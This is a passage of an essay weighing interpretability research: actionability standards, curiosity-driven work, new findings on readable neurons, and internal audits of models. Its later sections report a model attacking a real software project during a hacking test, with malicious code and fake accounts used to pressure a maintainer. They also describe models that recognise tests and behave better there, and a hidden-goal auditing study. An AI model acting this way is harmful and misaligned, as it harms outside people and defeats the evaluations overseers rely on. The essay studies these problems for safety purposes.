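The team also doubts that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a large network soon. When researchers switch off one part, other parts often make up for it, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part normally does. Modern models also work through long tasks using outside tools, and most existing methods don't handle this well. The team thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more with a proxy task than with ambitious reverse-engineering, though it doesn't claim that such reverse-engineering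 is useless.

### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose a similar but broader standard. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They judge the research by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the action has been tested. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" does badly on both criteria, while one that uses its findings to correct a model and measures the result does well. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

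They also object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer formally. It could put "answer formally" in the prompt, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on formal answers. It could also steer the model, which means finding a direction in the network's activity that represents formality and adding some of it to that activity whenever the model answers. A new steering method might work better than every older one and still work less well than the prompt.

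This is roughly what happened in AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. This result strongly supports prompting and fine-tuning for someone who only wants a model to behave in a certain way, and it gives the company little reason to look inside its chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about understanding, because a prompt that works doesn't show how the model produces formal answers or whether it will keep producing them in an unusual conversation.

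### The case for curiosity

The main objection to both proposals is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. Bau (2025) responded to the Google DeepMind team in *In Defense of Curiosity*, at a workshop that December. Orgad and colleagues summarize him as arguing for curiosity-driven research because researchers don't yet know which techniques will lead to insights they can act on.

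Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives examples of fields that once seemed irrelevant, including neural networks themselves and, before modern encryption, number theory. He also lists improvements to AI that came from studying models. For instance, researchers studying the internals of transformers found "induction heads", which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. That discovery later helped other researchers design better state space models, which are a different type of model.

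These examples show that research can have unplanned uses, but not how often it does. A list of neglected fields that became important leaves out the ones that stayed unimportant, so it can't show that a year of curiosity-driven research achieves more than a year of work on proxy tasks.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Orgad and colleagues don't expect every paper to have an immediate use, and the Google DeepMind team encourages researchers to explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests their findings. They disagree more about how soon research should be useful. The team wants results within about ten years and especially values work that is useful within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon. Number theory took far longer than that to become useful in encryption. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has much more reason to side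 with Bau.

Like the team, Bau argues for understanding as a means to other ends, though in his case nobody can name those ends yet. His argument doesn't depend on understanding being valuable in itself.

Potts also answers sceptics who think large networks are too complex to understand. He argues that people built these networks and that they are closed, deterministic systems, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. This is a good reason to try, although people designed the training procedure and not the mechanisms it produced.

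### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The goal of one study was understanding itself. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a neural network that plays chess better than any human, for directions that represent chess concepts. Some of the concepts they found were new to human players. According to Orgad and colleagues, the study showed that such concepts can be taught to grandmasters.

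This work aimed to learn about chess, as in Robbins's example of the surprising move, and not to change how AlphaZero plays. Prompting or fine-tuning therefore could not have replaced it, and its description of the network doesn't have to be perfectly faithful.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn about the world from a network's internals, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a network is safe to rely on. Orgad and colleagues count it among their best examples of actionable research, so their standard allows understanding as a goal, provided that someone outside the field can use it.

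### Single neurons may be readable after all

In autumn 2026 several researchers reported that the neurons they had given up on were easier to understand than almost anyone had thought. In an informal essay that October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

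Cammarata now thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition. On this account, a neuron that seems to detect unrelated things usually came to detect them one after another during training, with each leading to the next. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure, which Cammarata calls a rough guide, comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes. But other teams have reached similar conclusions by different methods. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by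 the AI company Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons correctly predict when the neurons fire. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages on which it fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they studied raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

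That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, which measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has many more neurons in total, so it needed about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest.

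Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, a person reading one line every five seconds would need more than 16 days to read the lines for a single token. In Lipton's terms, the new findings make language models more decomposable but still not simulatable.

The findings also bear on the argument about curiosity. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons, far longer than the two weeks that the Google DeepMind team recommends. Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Using neurons to control a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Using them to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a trained classifier. A company that only wants to filter harmful text should therefore still train a classifier if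 it has labelled examples.

### When a model recognises the test

People who care only about reliability may think they can ignore interpretability research, and so far the record mostly supports them. Potts, who defends interpretability, concedes that gains in safety seem to have come mainly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its answers, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find the cause inside the network.

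But these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A hospital can learn a lot by trying an X-ray network on local patients, because the network can't detect whether an image comes from a test set. Recent language models can often distinguish a test from real use, so they may behave differently in the two.

The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. In July 2026, while the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether Mythos 5 and seven other models would do something similar (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

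Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, two newer Anthropic models. These two also wrote in their reasoning much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as people intend), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

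More testing of the same kind wouldn't settle this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 95% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it will fail to recognise 50 and misbehave in about four of them, so its measured rate will be about 0.4%, a twentieth of the real one. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.4%.

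The error can also be in the opposite direction. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated. It might have attacked because it treated nobody as real, and might be more careful outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still count the attacks as violations of its instructions, and advise other testers to take such attacks seriously even when a model's output includes claims that it is in a simulation.

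Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to continue its task, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

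The model's reasons were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. These bad reasons always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Written reasoning is therefore an uncertain guide to why a model acts. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on it heavily without a clear way to verify it, but say they couldn't have understood the incident without it.

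All this supports looking inside models even if one cares only about how they behave. The usual test can't be trusted, so understanding would be a means to reliability, as it was when Caruana's team read the rule about asthma.

### How auditors have used internal evidence

According to Google DeepMind's account, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the researchers looked for the direction in its internal activity that went with this recognition, and weakened it.

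The method is simple. The researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, one that suggests a test and one that doesn't, and subtract the activations to get a vector v. During the alignment tests, they replace the model's activations h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets how much of v they remove. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of roughly 8%.

The change only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the rate of misbehavior in use could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, because removing v might have made the model more careless in general. An auditor could check this by removing other vectors of the same size. If that raised the rate to 7%, almost none of the increase would be due to suppressing test recognition. If the rate stayed near zero, suppressed test recognition would be a much more likely explanation.

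Google DeepMind's team presents this audit as a success for its own approach. The researchers used a vector from a single pair of prompts, which worked better than sparse autoencoders, and they understood very little of the rest of the network. But they had scored 0% using prompts and outputs alone, so the case also shows why someone interested only in behaviour may need access to a model's internals.

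Other researchers have tested auditing methods on models with planted faults. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Shone and Dunlap report that information about neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Developers normally judge these methods by whether the model now answers questions on the subject incorrectly, so here too, tests of behaviour would give false reassurance, even if the model never detected that it was being tested.

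### Why the tools can't yet certify a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that better interpretability could help people set limits on the errors a model might make. Such limits would be very useful to a bank or hospital, since no number of tests can cover everything a language model might do. But certifying a model requires much more than finding a hidden goal that someone planted. An auditor would have to show that the model contains nothing dangerous, a problem that Orgad and colleagues describe as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights anyone can download.

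Existing tools can also find things that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had checked so many that some were bound to look active by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that standard interpretability methods can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues had already found this with saliency maps. Méloux and colleagues extend the point to sparse autoencoders and even some methods that intervene on the network.

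The new results on neurons don't remove this difficulty. A network with a million neurons has two million poles. If an auditor searches them all for signs of deception with a test that gives a false alarm one time in 1,000, about 2,000 will look suspicious by chance. And if 2% of the poles are not yet understood, as in Cammarata's lower estimate, the auditor can't say what 40,000 of them do, and a rare but dangerous behaviour might depend on some of those.

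Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against alternatives. This would reduce false discoveries, but it wouldn't show that an auditor had found everything.

Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave, and rely on them for now. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects this kind of testing to start failing as the stakes rise and conditions become more adversarial.

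Developers can benefit from this combination before they fully understand a model. Internal evidence that is too weak to certify a model can still justify delaying its release. For example, nobody knew how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in use, but Anthropic had good reason not to rely on its score of 0%.
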